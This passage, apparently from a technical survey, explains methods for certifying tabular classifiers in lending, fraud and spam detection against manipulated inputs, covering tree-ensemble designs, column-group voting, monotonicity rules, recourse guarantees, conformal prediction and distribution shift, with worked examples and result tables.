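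A constant model would score 50% everywhere in this table. On the credit data, the certified model scores barely above 50% with one changed category, even if the numbers stay fixed. On the census data, it scores clearly above 50% with one change and about 50% with two.

Horváth and colleagues stress that including categories helps against numerical changes. At a radius of 0.75 on the census data, the model with categories scored 29.3% even with two categories changed, while the model without categories scored 27.4%. The comparison is correct, but both scores are far below 50%.

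### How much a better proof could recover

Some of the losses in joint certificates come from loose proofs. Lee and colleagues measured this on the black-and-white digits by trying every change of one or two pixels. With one pixel changed, the network's true robust accuracy was 95.4% and its certified accuracy was 92.1%. With two, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%, so about 15 percentage points of true robust accuracy went uncertified.

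The gap can be larger for other models. For decision trees that use each column at most once, Lee and colleagues avoid the gap by using the trees' structure to calculate the exact effect of a change on the vote. On data about chemical compounds, the general bound on the vote was too low by an average of 36 percentage points for one change and 40 for two.

This doesn't explain the stump models' losses at radius 0. For changes to categories alone, the calculation of Horváth and colleagues is exact. If it fails to certify a correct decision, some combination of permitted categories overturns that decision. A tighter bound therefore couldn't make the drop from 77.5% to 36.7% on the census data any smaller.

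Some of these combinations may be impossible. The census data record marital status and family relationship in separate columns, so one change can turn a married husband into a husband who has never married. Business rules could exclude such rows and raise certified accuracy without changing the model.

Other losses are unavoidable because the category carries information that the model needs. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants who differ only in whether they have a job. Of the 600 with a job, 540 repay their loans, and of the 400 without one, 80 do. A model that approves only applicants with jobs is right about the 540 with jobs who repay and the 320 without jobs who don't, so its accuracy is 86%. Changing the employment column reverses every decision, so its certified accuracy is zero. The lender can establish this by running the model twice per applicant, so a faster algorithm would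 not help.

Any model certified against changes to employment must give applicants with and without jobs the same answer. The most accurate choice here is to approve everyone, which is correct for 620 applicants, or 62%.

The same limit applies to any table. If an attacker can set a column to any value, certified accuracy can't exceed the accuracy of the best possible model that doesn't use that column. If a model certifies its decision for one row, it must make the same decision for every row that differs only in that column. A model without the column could make that decision too, so it would be right on every row that the first model classifies correctly and certifies. If the attacker can change r columns, the argument applies to every set of r columns, and the lowest limit comes from the set whose removal reduces accuracy most.

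On the census data, this limit is far above what the stump models achieved. The model without categories scored 74.9% at radius 0 no matter how many categories changed, while the model with categories scored 36.7% with three changes. Most of that loss therefore came from how heavily the model relied on categories, and training against category changes might reduce it. The credit data leave less room for improvement. Without categories, the model scored 56.1%, only slightly better than guessing. Unless someone can build a much better model from the same numeric features, no model can be certified to score much higher when all seven categories can change.

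Such a certificate is useful to a lender when the change shouldn't affect the decision. A real job loss should affect it, so it doesn't belong in the perturbation set. Falsely claiming to have a job shouldn't, but the lender can't tell from the form that the claim is false. The 62% limit applies as long as the lender relies on what applicants write. If it confirms employment with the employer, applicants can no longer change the column freely, and the lender can use the 86% model again.

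## Models designed so that checking them is cheap

The methods described so far mostly search for a proof of robustness after the model is trained. A lender that has not yet trained its model can instead restrict the model's structure so that the proof is easy. Ensembles of one-split trees are an extreme case, because they are easy to check against a box but can't model interactions between columns. Other restrictions leave the model more flexible.

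### Trees with widely spaced thresholds

Many trees are hard to verify together because a change that lowers one tree's result can raise another's. In the earlier example, the applicant's income was 3,000 and could vary by 300 in either direction, and the two trees had thresholds at 2,800 and 3,200. Each tree returned 2 on the applicant's side of its threshold and −1 on the other. Adding the two worst results gave −2, but no income is both below 2,800 and above 3,200.

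If the second tree's threshold is raised from 3,200 to 3,500, incomes between 2,700 and 3,300 can cross only the first tree's threshold. Adding each tree's worst result then gives −1 + 2 = 1, which is the true minimum, so this simple sum certifies the approval.

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, turn this into a requirement on the whole model. If each column can change by up to k in either direction, any two thresholds on the same column in different trees must be more than 2k apart, so a change to one column can affect at most one tree. With k = 300, if one tree tests income against 2,500, another can test it against 3,200 but not 3,000. Thresholds within the same tree can be as close as the data require.

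The argument also works with separate limits for each column. If income can rise by 300 but not fall, income thresholds in different trees need to be only slightly more than 300 apart.

In this design, called a large-spread ensemble, each tree casts one vote. To overturn a decision by 101 trees, an attacker needs 51 of them to vote the other way. For each tree, the checker finds the smallest change that would flip its vote, then combines the 51 smallest of these changes. They affect different columns, so an attacker can make them all at once. If the combined change is larger than the threat model allows, the decision is certified. For a model with N nodes and m trees, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m for any of the usual distance measures.

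Boosted trees return numbers instead of votes, which makes checking harder again under some threat models. For an L-infinity limit, the checker adds up the worst leaf value that the row can reach in each tree, which takes linear time. For L0, L1 and L2 limits, the attacker has to choose which trees to target within the limit. This is the knapsack problem again, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) proves that the check remains NP-hard. As with one-split trees, going through every possible total size of the attacker's changes works well in practice.

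Ordinary training does not produce such models. When Calzavara and colleagues tried to pick suitable trees from standard random forests, every pair broke the rule because the trees used the same thresholds on the most important columns. Their 2023 algorithm therefore trains more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts and moves the remaining conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, though it sometimes fails to assemble enough trees. The 2024 version modifies the LightGBM library so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use any other threshold too close to it.

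The table shows results at the largest L-infinity radius tested on each dataset. Certified accuracy for the ordinary boosted model is given as a range because the older verifier ran out of time on many rows.

| Model and data | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Certified, ordinary | Certified, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 voting trees, malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
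| 101 voting trees, web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Boosted trees, web spam | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

On the malware data, an ordinary forest of 25 trees was also 88% accurate, so the restriction cancelled the benefit of the other 76 trees. Boosting avoided this loss of accuracy, probably because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

However, the radii are tiny. A radius of 0.0008 is a change of 8 in an income column with a range of 10,000. At a radius of 0.1, different trees' thresholds on the same column would have to be more than a fifth of its range apart, so at most five trees could use that column. Equal accuracy at 0.0008 is therefore weak evidence that accuracy would stay equal for the larger changes a lender might care about. The boosted models were also tested on only one non-image dataset.

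The gain in speed is clearer. For 500 web-spam rows, an existing verifier took 2,142 seconds on an ordinary boosted model, while the new checker took 4 seconds on a large-spread model of the same size. In the 2023 tests on digit images, the existing verifier left 166 cases undecided after ten minutes each, while the new checker finished the whole test set in 129 seconds. The existing verifier was still faster in some comparisons. On boosted trees for digit images, it took 1 second at the smallest radius, while the new checker took 13.

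A lender has to choose the radius before training. If it later wants to cover larger changes, adding up each tree's worst leaf still gives a sound bound, but it may be loose. Derived columns also make the bound looser, because changing the loan amount can affect three trees at once, through the amount, the instalment and the ratio.

With an L0 limit, a changed column can take any value and could cross thresholds in every tree that uses it, so the spacing rule allows each column in only one tree. On the web-spam data, which has 254 columns, this restriction lowered accuracy from 99% to 96%. Calzavara and colleagues certified 91% of the test rows against one changed column and 79% against three.

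### Voting over separate groups of columns

Nothing in this last rule depends on trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, divide the columns into separate groups, train one submodel on each group and let the submodels vote. A changed column can alter only one vote. If 11 submodels vote 9 to 2 for approval, three changed columns can at worst reduce the result to 6 to 5. In general, the number of changed columns that a decision is certain to survive is

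r = ⌊(v_1 − v_2 − t)/2⌋,

where v_1 and v_2 are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

This certificate needs no distance, scaling or noise. Changed columns can take any value, whether they contain numbers or categories. The submodels can be of any type as long as they are deterministic. A lender could therefore use tabular foundation models, which have no verifier of their own, although Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test them.

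The guarantee also covers the training data. Suppose a lender buys one column from an outside supplier, and someone falsifies it in every training row and in the new application. This still affects only one submodel. The training labels must be correct, however, because all the submodels learn from them, so one false label could influence every vote.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with randomized ablation, a form of smoothing that hides randomly chosen columns in each copy of the input. The tasks were to predict temperatures to within 3°C and house prices to within 15%. The median guarantee in the table is the largest number of changed columns for which at least half the test rows were both correctly predicted and certified.

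| Data | Method | Median guarantee | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Column groups | 4 columns | 76.1% |
| Weather | Column groups | 1 column | 85.3% |
| Weather | Randomized ablation | 1 column | 75.2% |
| House prices | Column groups | 3 columns | 65.5% |
| House prices | Column groups | 1 column | 84.6% |
| House prices | Randomized ablation | 1 column | 67.2% |

The column-group models were boosted trees, while randomized ablation had to use linear models because it does not work with trees. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method still did better than randomized ablation when it used linear submodels. They describe the additional protection as "essentially for free". That is fair in comparison with randomized ablation, but within their own method, going from one column to three on the house-price data lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

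Certification is fast because each submodel runs only once. With 21 submodels, it took 0.0001 seconds per row on the weather data, compared with 0.31 seconds for randomized ablation, which needs up to 100,000 runs. On the house price data, it was about 1,100 times as fast.

The accuracy loss can be much larger when the outcome depends on combinations of columns. Suppose 400 applicants fall into four equal groups, with low or high incomes and small or large loans, and only those with low incomes and large loans default. A model that uses both columns can classify everyone correctly. A submodel that uses only income can't distinguish the half of low-income applicants who default from the half who don't, so it can classify at most 300 of the 400 correctly, which is no better than approving everyone. A submodel that uses only the loan amount has the same limit.

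The instalment-to-income ratio puts most of this information into one column, but that column belongs to only one group. The submodel for that group is the best of the 11, but it has only one vote, so the others can outvote it.

Derived columns also weaken the guarantee. If the loan amount, the instalment and the ratio are in three different groups, one change on the form can alter three votes, the most a 9–2 result can withstand. Putting every derived column in the same group as its inputs would fix this, but in the loan table that would put income, amount, rate, term, instalment and ratio in one group, leaving only employment, region and age for the others.

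Alternatively, the lender can leave the columns where they are and count how many groups each form entry can affect. Here the loan amount affects three groups, and income affects two, its own and that of the ratio. Together they affect four, so a 9–2 vote is guaranteed to hold if either entry changes, but not if both do. Finding the best guarantee when entries affect overlapping sets of groups is NP-hard in general, but a lender whose form has only a few changeable entries can check every combination.

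Keeping all the one-hot columns for a categorical feature in the same group also helps. Changing the feature's value changes two of those columns. If the two are in different groups, the change can alter two votes, and a guarantee for three columns then covers only one such change. Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned inputs to groups at random, and many of the 352 inputs in the house-price data are probably one-hot columns.

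### Rules that the model obeys for every input

A lender can let one model see all the columns and instead restrict how its score responds to them. The most common such rule is monotonicity. A score F never falls as column j rises if, for every pair of inputs x and x' that differ only in that column,

x_j ≤ x'_j implies F(x) ≤ F(x').

The XGBoost library can enforce monotonicity in boosted trees by controlling the order of the values on the two sides of each split. This often reduces performance only slightly. In the Twitter spam experiments by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary XGBoost model detected 87.0% of spam accounts with a false positive rate of 2.3%, and a monotone one detected 86.7% with a rate of 2.7%. A monotone neural network detected 86.0% with a rate of 3.9%.

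Monotonicity makes it almost trivial to certify decisions about individual applicants. If a lender's score never falls as income rises and never rises with the loan amount, the row with the lowest income and the largest loan gets the lowest score in a box. If the model approves that row, it approves every row in the box, so one run is enough to verify the whole box, however many trees the model has.

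This also works with derived columns if their rules agree with the rules for the columns they are computed from. Here, the score must also never rise with the instalment or the ratio. Then entering a higher income or a smaller loan can never lower the applicant's score, even after the feature pipeline has recalculated the derived columns. The loan term is more difficult because a longer term lowers the instalment, which can help the applicant, but the lender may consider long loans riskier in themselves.

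Whether the rule protects against manipulation depends on its direction. If a malware detector's score never falls when content is added to a program, attackers can't hide malicious code by adding harmless code. For income, the sensible rule is that a higher figure never hurts an application, which gives no protection against applicants who overstate theirs. The lender still has to check that the decision would be the same at the lowest income the applicant might really have.

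Chen and colleagues train models to obey four more kinds of rule. In their Twitter data, spammers can easily change eight of the 15 columns, including the number of tweets.

- Stability limits how much the score can change when a spammer gives one of these cheap columns any other value.
- The high-confidence rule says that if the model is at least 98% confident that an account is spam, changing one cheap column can't make it pass as legitimate.
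- Redundancy extends this to several cheap columns that measure similar things, such as total tweets and daily tweets. To escape a confident detection, a spammer has to change columns of more than one kind.
- The small-neighbourhood rule limits how much the score can change when every column moves by up to a tenth of its standard deviation.

The strength of these rules depends on the limits chosen. If the standard logistic function converts scores to probabilities, 98% confidence is a score of 3.89, and accounts with scores below zero pass as legitimate. The stability rule for Twitter accounts allows a change of 8, so changing one cheap column could take an account from 98% to less than 2% without breaking the rule. The small-neighbourhood rule allows a change of 5, which is also enough to hide the account. Only the high-confidence and redundancy rules guarantee that an account detected with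 high confidence will still be detected.

No standard library enforces all these rules, so Chen and colleagues use a loop of counterexample and repair.

1. Add a tree to the model.
2. Use an integer-programming solver to look for two inputs that together break a rule.
3. If the solver finds such a pair, add a constraint that excludes it, and retrain the model under all the constraints collected so far.
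4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solver proves that no such pair exists, then add the next tree.

One example is a detector of web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many background processes, so more processes should never make a page less suspicious. The solver found a case where the model rated a page with one process as more suspicious than an otherwise identical page with three. The repair adds the constraint R_1 ≤ R_2, where R_1 is the model's score for the page with one process and R_2 is its score for the page with three. This also fixes every other pair of pages that activates the same parts of the model.

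The loop always ends, but it fails if no model of the current form satisfies all the constraints. Training is also slow, with a median time of 29 hours for Twitter accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary boosted trees. The models were small, with at most ten trees for the Twitter data.

The table shows what each rule cost on the Twitter accounts.

| Rules enforced | Spam accounts detected | False positive rate |
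|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

With all five rules, the model misses 184 of every 1,000 spam accounts instead of 130. For monotonicity alone, XGBoost's built-in method gave better results than the loop.

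Removing the cheap columns would also stop spammers from exploiting them, but it can reduce detection much more than the high-confidence rule does. A model without the four cheap columns detected only 79.9% of spam links. A model that used them under the rule detected 97.6%, close to the 99.0% of an unrestricted model, although its false positive rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for the unrestricted model.

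Certified accuracy is measured on a particular test set, so it may fall when spammers change their behavior. A proof of a global property also covers accounts unlike any in the training data, and it holds until the model changes. For spam links, Chen and colleagues found violations of global properties in every neural network trained against attacks.

The proof does not guarantee that the model stays accurate or that the rules stay relevant. To decide which columns were cheap to change, Chen and colleagues examined 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those with longer names. If such prices change, the model will still satisfy its rules, but the rules may protect the wrong columns.

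### Promising rejected applicants a way to be approved

A rejected applicant may want to know what to change in order to be approved. Researchers call an affordable change that reverses the decision recourse. Robustness requires the same decision for all changes in a set, while recourse requires an approval for at least one:

f(x') = approve for some x' in A(x),

where A(x) contains the changes that the applicant can afford.

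Guarantees of robustness and recourse can conflict. If a lender certifies that no change within a certain budget can reverse a rejection, the applicant has no recourse within that budget. The lender can offer both guarantees only by separating real changes from false claims. For example, it could guarantee approval to applicants who pay off a debt, which it can confirm, while ensuring that an unconfirmed claim about income does not change the decision.

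The lender can easily check one proposed action by running the model on the changed application. It is harder to train a model that gives most rejected applicants an action they could realistically take. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, November 2026) does this for boosted trees.

Suppose an applicant earns 2,300, asks for a loan of 16,000 and has an effort budget of 10. Raising the income to 2,500 uses 6 of that budget, and reducing the loan to below 15,000 uses 7. The model has two trees and approves applicants with positive scores.

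- The first returns 2 if income is at least 2,500 and −1 otherwise.
- The second returns 1 if the loan is below 15,000 and −1 otherwise.

The applicant scores −2. CERBO goes through the trees in order and commits to the best side of each split that the applicant can reach with the remaining effort. In the first tree, it chooses an income of at least 2,500, which gives 2 points and leaves 4 units of effort. A smaller loan would take more than 4 units, so the second tree gives −1. The total is 1, which proves that raising the income to 2,500 is enough for approval.

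Adding the worst reachable leaves, as a robustness check does, would give −2. This kind of bound can never prove recourse, because it also covers the option of doing nothing, which leads to a rejection. Hossain and colleagues show that an earlier training method, RABIT, relies on such a bound. With CERBO, the operator sets a target recourse rate, such as 70% of rejected people. After each new tree, the training algorithm counts how many rejected people in the training data have a certified action and adjusts the weight given to recourse accordingly.

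This reduced accuracy surprisingly little on credit data from the scoring company FICO. Effort was measured in percentiles and limited to 0.1, which is equivalent to moving from the 40th to the 50th percentile in one column. An ordinary XGBoost model was 72.8% accurate, but a search found an action within that limit for only 9% of the people it rejected. CERBO's model was 71.9% accurate, and 91% of the people it rejected had such an action.

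The comparison with RABIT is closer. In RABIT's own test, with accuracy about the same, the share of people who were either approved or had recourse rose from 90.0% to 99.2% on the FICO data and from 63.7% to 76.9% on bail decisions. Using a separate sample, Hossain and colleagues could also guarantee recourse for at least 70% of future rejected applicants in 11 of 12 settings, compared with two for RABIT. This guarantee covers the rate in the whole population, but does not ensure recourse for each applicant or equal rates for different groups.

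The certifier typically takes 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person on these models and 7.8 milliseconds on XGBoost and LightGBM models, while an exact solver takes 0.9 to 4.1 seconds. But the certifier misses many actions. In a sample of people rejected by CERBO's models, the exact solver found recourse for 79%, an ordinary search for 77%, and the certifier for 57%. The certifier is therefore most useful during training. A lender that wants to advise applicants should use the search, then run the model on the result to check it.

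The guarantee applies only when people can change each column separately, so it doesn't cover one-hot categories or actions that affect several columns. For example, CERBO might propose a loan of 11,000 while leaving the instalment at 398.57. The lender should run the proposed application through its feature pipeline and the model again before promising anything. It also has to decide how long the promise will last, because a retrained model might reject the same application.

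Hossain and colleagues add that an action can reverse a model's decision without improving the outcome the model predicts. A lender could approve every applicant who follows its advice, as promised, even if they repay no more often than before.

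## Guarantees that hold on average instead of for every input

CERBO's recourse guarantee applies to a rate across a population, and lenders can get robustness guarantees of the same kind. These can require far less computation than certifying every application, but they allow some failures and don't limit where the failures occur.

### What an average allows

The certificates described so far are pointwise guarantees, because each one concerns the application at hand. A marginal guarantee bounds an error rate over randomly drawn applications. Let X be the honest form and X' the form the lender receives, which can be any form in B(X). The guarantee is

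P(the robustness check passes X', although f(X') ≠ f(X)) ≤ α.

This error is called a false approval, whether the decision is to grant or refuse the loan. With α at 2% and 10,000 applications, the lender should expect up to about 200 false approvals. The guarantee would still hold if all 200 fell among 500 self-employed applicants, or 40% of that group.

The 0.1% error probability in randomized smoothing, by contrast, bounds the chance of a wrong certificate separately for each input, including the most unusual ones.

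### Conformal prediction

Many marginal guarantees come from conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted outcome with a set that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The usual version has four steps.

1. Set aside n past applications with known outcomes that played no part in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
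3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new application, include every outcome whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and α at 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every outcome the model gives a probability of at least 20%. An applicant with an 85% probability of repaying gets the set {repay}, while one with a 70% probability gets {repay, default}.

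The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 applications, 99 old and one new, is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability at least 90%. The 90% coverage guarantee holds for any type of model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 cases, coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 cases by about 1.

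*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other errors. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, which lies between 0 and B and never rises with λ. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + ... + L_n(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The extra B covers the largest possible loss on that case. With 499 calibration cases, a limit of 2% and a loss of 0 or 1, the lender can accept up to nine failures, because (9 + 1)/500 = 2%. With fewer than 49 cases, even zero failures would not be enough to meet the limit. The bound is nearly tight. According to *ReCIRC* (2026), the expected loss under mild conditions is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 1.6% here.

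### Rare outcomes

Overall coverage can be high even when coverage of a rare class is very poor. If 2% of payments are fraudulent and the prediction sets cover 91% of honest payments, they need to cover only 41% of fraudulent payments to reach 90% overall. If they cover 91.8% of honest payments, they need to cover only about 2% of fraudulent ones. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found this effect in chemistry data, where the shortfall in the rare class grew as the classes became more imbalanced.

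*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measured coverage of the rarer class on 15 tabular datasets, with a target of 90%. The average was 30.5%. In a dataset where 1.7% of the examples are truck failures, coverage of the failures was 0.8% with boosted trees.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class. This raised the average to 92.2% and coverage of truck failures to 89.8%. On credit-card defaults in Taiwan, coverage rose from 57.7% to 90.3%. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a similar gain for fraud, where one method's coverage rose from 90% to its 95% target, but the prediction sets often became larger. A set that contains both "fraud" and "honest" counts as covering a fraud case, although it doesn't identify the case as fraud.

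Separate thresholds also require enough rare cases for calibration. Covering 99% of fraud requires at least 99 known frauds. In the card-payment data used by Singh and colleagues, where 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, that takes about 58,000 labelled payments. A lender can also set a separate threshold for each subgroup, but four employment types in four regions make 16 groups, and a 2% limit in each requires at least 784 calibration cases in total.

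### Coverage when someone alters the form

An altered form is not exchangeable with honest ones. Robust conformal prediction therefore scores each outcome on every honest form that could have been altered into the received one, and uses the lowest score. The real honest form is among these, so if the ordinary prediction set for that form contains the true outcome, the robust set does too.

In the example with a 20% cut-off, the predicted probability of default might be 15% for the form as received. If applicants can overstate income by up to 300, the lender also has to consider incomes up to 300 below the stated one. If the predicted probability reaches 30% at one of them, the set becomes {repay, default}.

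The method needs sound bounds on the model's output, which can come from a neural-network verifier, smoothing or, in principle, a tree verifier. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the verifier-based version and a probabilistic one that sets separate thresholds for data and perturbations. Another approach combines models trained on separate parts of the data. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), this also protects against falsified training rows.

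Smoothing now takes much less computation for this purpose. Earlier methods used about 10,000 noisy copies per input, but *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) needed 150 on CIFAR-10, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) uses only one. The one-sample method adds noise once to each calibration case and each new input, then aims for higher coverage than it needs. The smoothing formula that limits how far a change can lower a vote also limits how far it can lower coverage. With income noise of 375 and overstatements of up to 300, the lender has to aim for 98.1% coverage to guarantee 90%. It must also draw new noise for every application, because an attacker who knows the noise can break the guarantee.

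### A cheap test calibrated against an expensive certificate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) uses the same idea to avoid running a full certificate on every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full certificate with a proxy certificate, a test that takes little compute.

1. Run the expensive certificate on a few hundred recent inputs. Their true labels are not needed.
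2. Add noise to each input once and record the model's score for the predicted class. An input passes the test if this score is above a threshold λ.
3. Count the inputs that pass the test but have no certificate. Choose the lowest λ for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most a corrected limit α_r.
4. For each new input, add noise once and apply the test.

If the honest input has a certificate, no permitted change can flip its decision, so false approvals can come only from uncertified inputs. A permitted change can still make an uncertified input more likely to pass. The corrected limit, α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), accounts for that increase. With α at 5%, σ at 0.5 and a radius r of 0.25, α_r is 1.6%, which allows seven uncertified passes among 500 calibration inputs.

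The lender can use the test alone or run the compute-intensive certificate as a fallback on every input that fails the test. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with α at 5%. The certified shares include inputs that were given the wrong label, and the run counts include the 50 runs used to choose the label.

| L2 radius | Certified by smoothing, 2,000 runs | Certified by the test alone, 51 runs | Average runs with fallback |
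|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 1,512 |

At radius 0.14, the test alone had a false-approval rate of 2.29% and a certified accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 56.1% for smoothing. With the fallback, the certified share was 72.4%, slightly higher than for smoothing because it includes the test's false approvals. The guarantee therefore still holds only on average, even though many inputs get a full certificate. At radius 0.75, the test could not certify any inputs.

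The 5% limit caps false approvals as a share of all inputs, so if 56.1% of inputs pass, false approvals could make up 8.9% of those passes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, about 6% of passes were false approvals overall, but the rate was 12% for cats and deer. It was 10–11% for scores just above the threshold and 0.1% for the top tenth of scores. If loan data behave similarly, most false approvals would involve borderline applicants.

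Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method only on photographs and news articles, and no test of a similar method on a table with mixed columns appears to have been published. The theory allows such tables, given a sound certificate and noise with known bounds, but protecting against category changes can require many calibration applications. With the earlier noise, which keeps the employment type 70% of the time, one change can make a false approval seven times as likely. Keeping a 5% limit after such a change means calibrating to 0.71%, which requires at least 139 applications. Two such changes require at least 979.

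The method would also save little time for many tabular models. A model that classifies 100,000 rows a second needs only 0.02 seconds for 2,000 runs. The method looks more useful for tabular foundation models, or for the 8-billion-parameter language models in the network-traffic tests.

### Random changes are not attacks

A check that takes even less computation draws random changes that obey the business rules and counts how many alter the decision. If none of 10,000 does, the true share of such changes that alter the decision is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence, however many columns the table has. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to a whole population by sampling inputs and perturbing each at random. It estimates the risk directly for some inputs and uses a linear model to predict it for the others, so the result is an estimate rather than a proven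 bound.

An attacker doesn't choose changes at random. If only one of the 100 million combinations in the earlier eight-column example gets a fraudulent application approved, 10,000 random draws have a 0.01% chance of finding it, but an attacker who can try every combination is certain to.

Numerical columns have a similar problem. Suppose a linear model's decision boundary is 0.5 away from an applicant. If the table has 28 columns, about 0.3% of random changes of length 1 cross the boundary, and with 756 columns practically none do. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary crosses it in both cases, so random tests become more misleading as the number of columns grows.

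Random changes are a better model of accidents, such as typing errors and missing data. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) looks for confident predictions that depend on too few fields. The method replaces fields with neutral values, starting with those that support the prediction most, and records when the prediction changes. On seven tabular datasets, ranking cases by this result and reviewing the top 20% caught 88.9% of the confident predictions that were fragile under random masking and noise. Ranking them by the model's confidence or a related score caught 32–37%. The paper states that these certificates, despite their name, are not formal guarantees.

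### "Probably approximately" global certificates

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, sample the inputs at random but check each one against worst-case changes. They measure the robustness radius and the model's confidence for every sampled input. For each confidence level κ, they then report the smallest radius ρ found among inputs with at least that confidence. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

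P(radius of X < ρ, given confidence in X ≥ κ) < ε/p_min,

where p_min is a lower bound on the share of inputs with that much confidence.

With δ at 1%, ε at 0.25% and p_min at 5%, the method needs 31,635 inputs and limits the share of exceptions to 5%. A stricter setting, with ε at 0.01% and p_min at 1%, limits the share to 1% but needs 989,534 inputs. These numbers don't depend on the number of columns, because the proof uses only two values per input.

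Measuring the radii can still be slow. For the 300-tree physics model in the earlier timing comparison, measuring 31,635 rows would take about 11 hours with the merging method and about four years with the exact solver. An attack is faster but may overestimate a radius, so a guarantee based on it covers only changes that the attack can find.

Blohm and colleagues tested the method only on images, and 211 of 230 trials were consistent with the guarantee. They created their samples by adding noise to existing images, which may explain some of the exceptions. A large lender could use real applications instead. But the guarantee concerns inputs that haven't been manipulated. Manipulating a form may raise the model's confidence, so the lender can't safely use that confidence to look up the radius for a form it receives.

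### When the next application is not like the last ones

Marginal guarantees get weaker when the data change. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows that conformal coverage falls by at most this distance, so if the distance is 3 percentage points, 90% coverage stays at or above 87%. The global certificate is more sensitive. If the distance is Λ, its limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ), and a distance of one percentage point raises the limit in the example from 5% to 31%.

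Fraud can change completely even when the overall shift in payments is small. If criminals replace every old scheme with a new one and fraud still makes up 0.17% of payments, the total shift is at most 0.17 percentage points. Overall coverage barely changes, but the separate guarantee for the fraud class no longer applies, because the new fraud may have nothing in common with the old.

Giving recent cases more weight can help with gradual drift. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proves a bound for such weights, with a penalty for the remaining differences between past and new cases. But lenders may wait 36 months to learn whether a borrower has repaid, and they never learn whether rejected applicants would have. Proxy certificates don't need outcomes, so the lender can recalibrate them on last month's applications. Those applications must be honest, which the lender may not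 be able to check.

Applicants also respond to the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a number L to measure how strongly the data change when the decision rule changes. For L below 1, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². In their lending example, L is the effect of getting a loan on the probability of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants' scores. If that effect is 10 percentage points and no hundredth of the score range contains more than 5% of applicants, L is 0.5 and the lender needs about four times as much data as it would if L were 0. If L is 0.9, it needs about 100 times as much. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such setting, although some lenders might still achieve both.

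*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead calibrates for a range of ways people might alter their inputs. Its guarantee remains strong if that range approximately includes what they actually do.

None of these methods limits the damage if an attacker chooses which applications arrive. A fraudster who finds one profile that causes a false approval can submit it a thousand times. A randomized test makes a new random draw for each submission, so an application that passes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A lender therefore needs to limit repeated and near-identical applications.

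### Abstaining and asking a person

A system can pass a case to staff when its conformal set contains both outcomes or neither. If coverage is set separately at 90% for people who default, the system automatically treats at most 10% of them as likely to repay, on average. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) uses two-label sets in this way to select transactions for human review. The best of its three models turned more of the sets that needed review into clear alerts.

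The main drawback is the number of reviews. The table averages results over all 15 datasets that Singh and colleagues tested, with a penalty of 10 for a missed rare case and 1 for a false alarm.

| Method | Rare cases covered | Sent to review | Cost of errors per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold, no abstention | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
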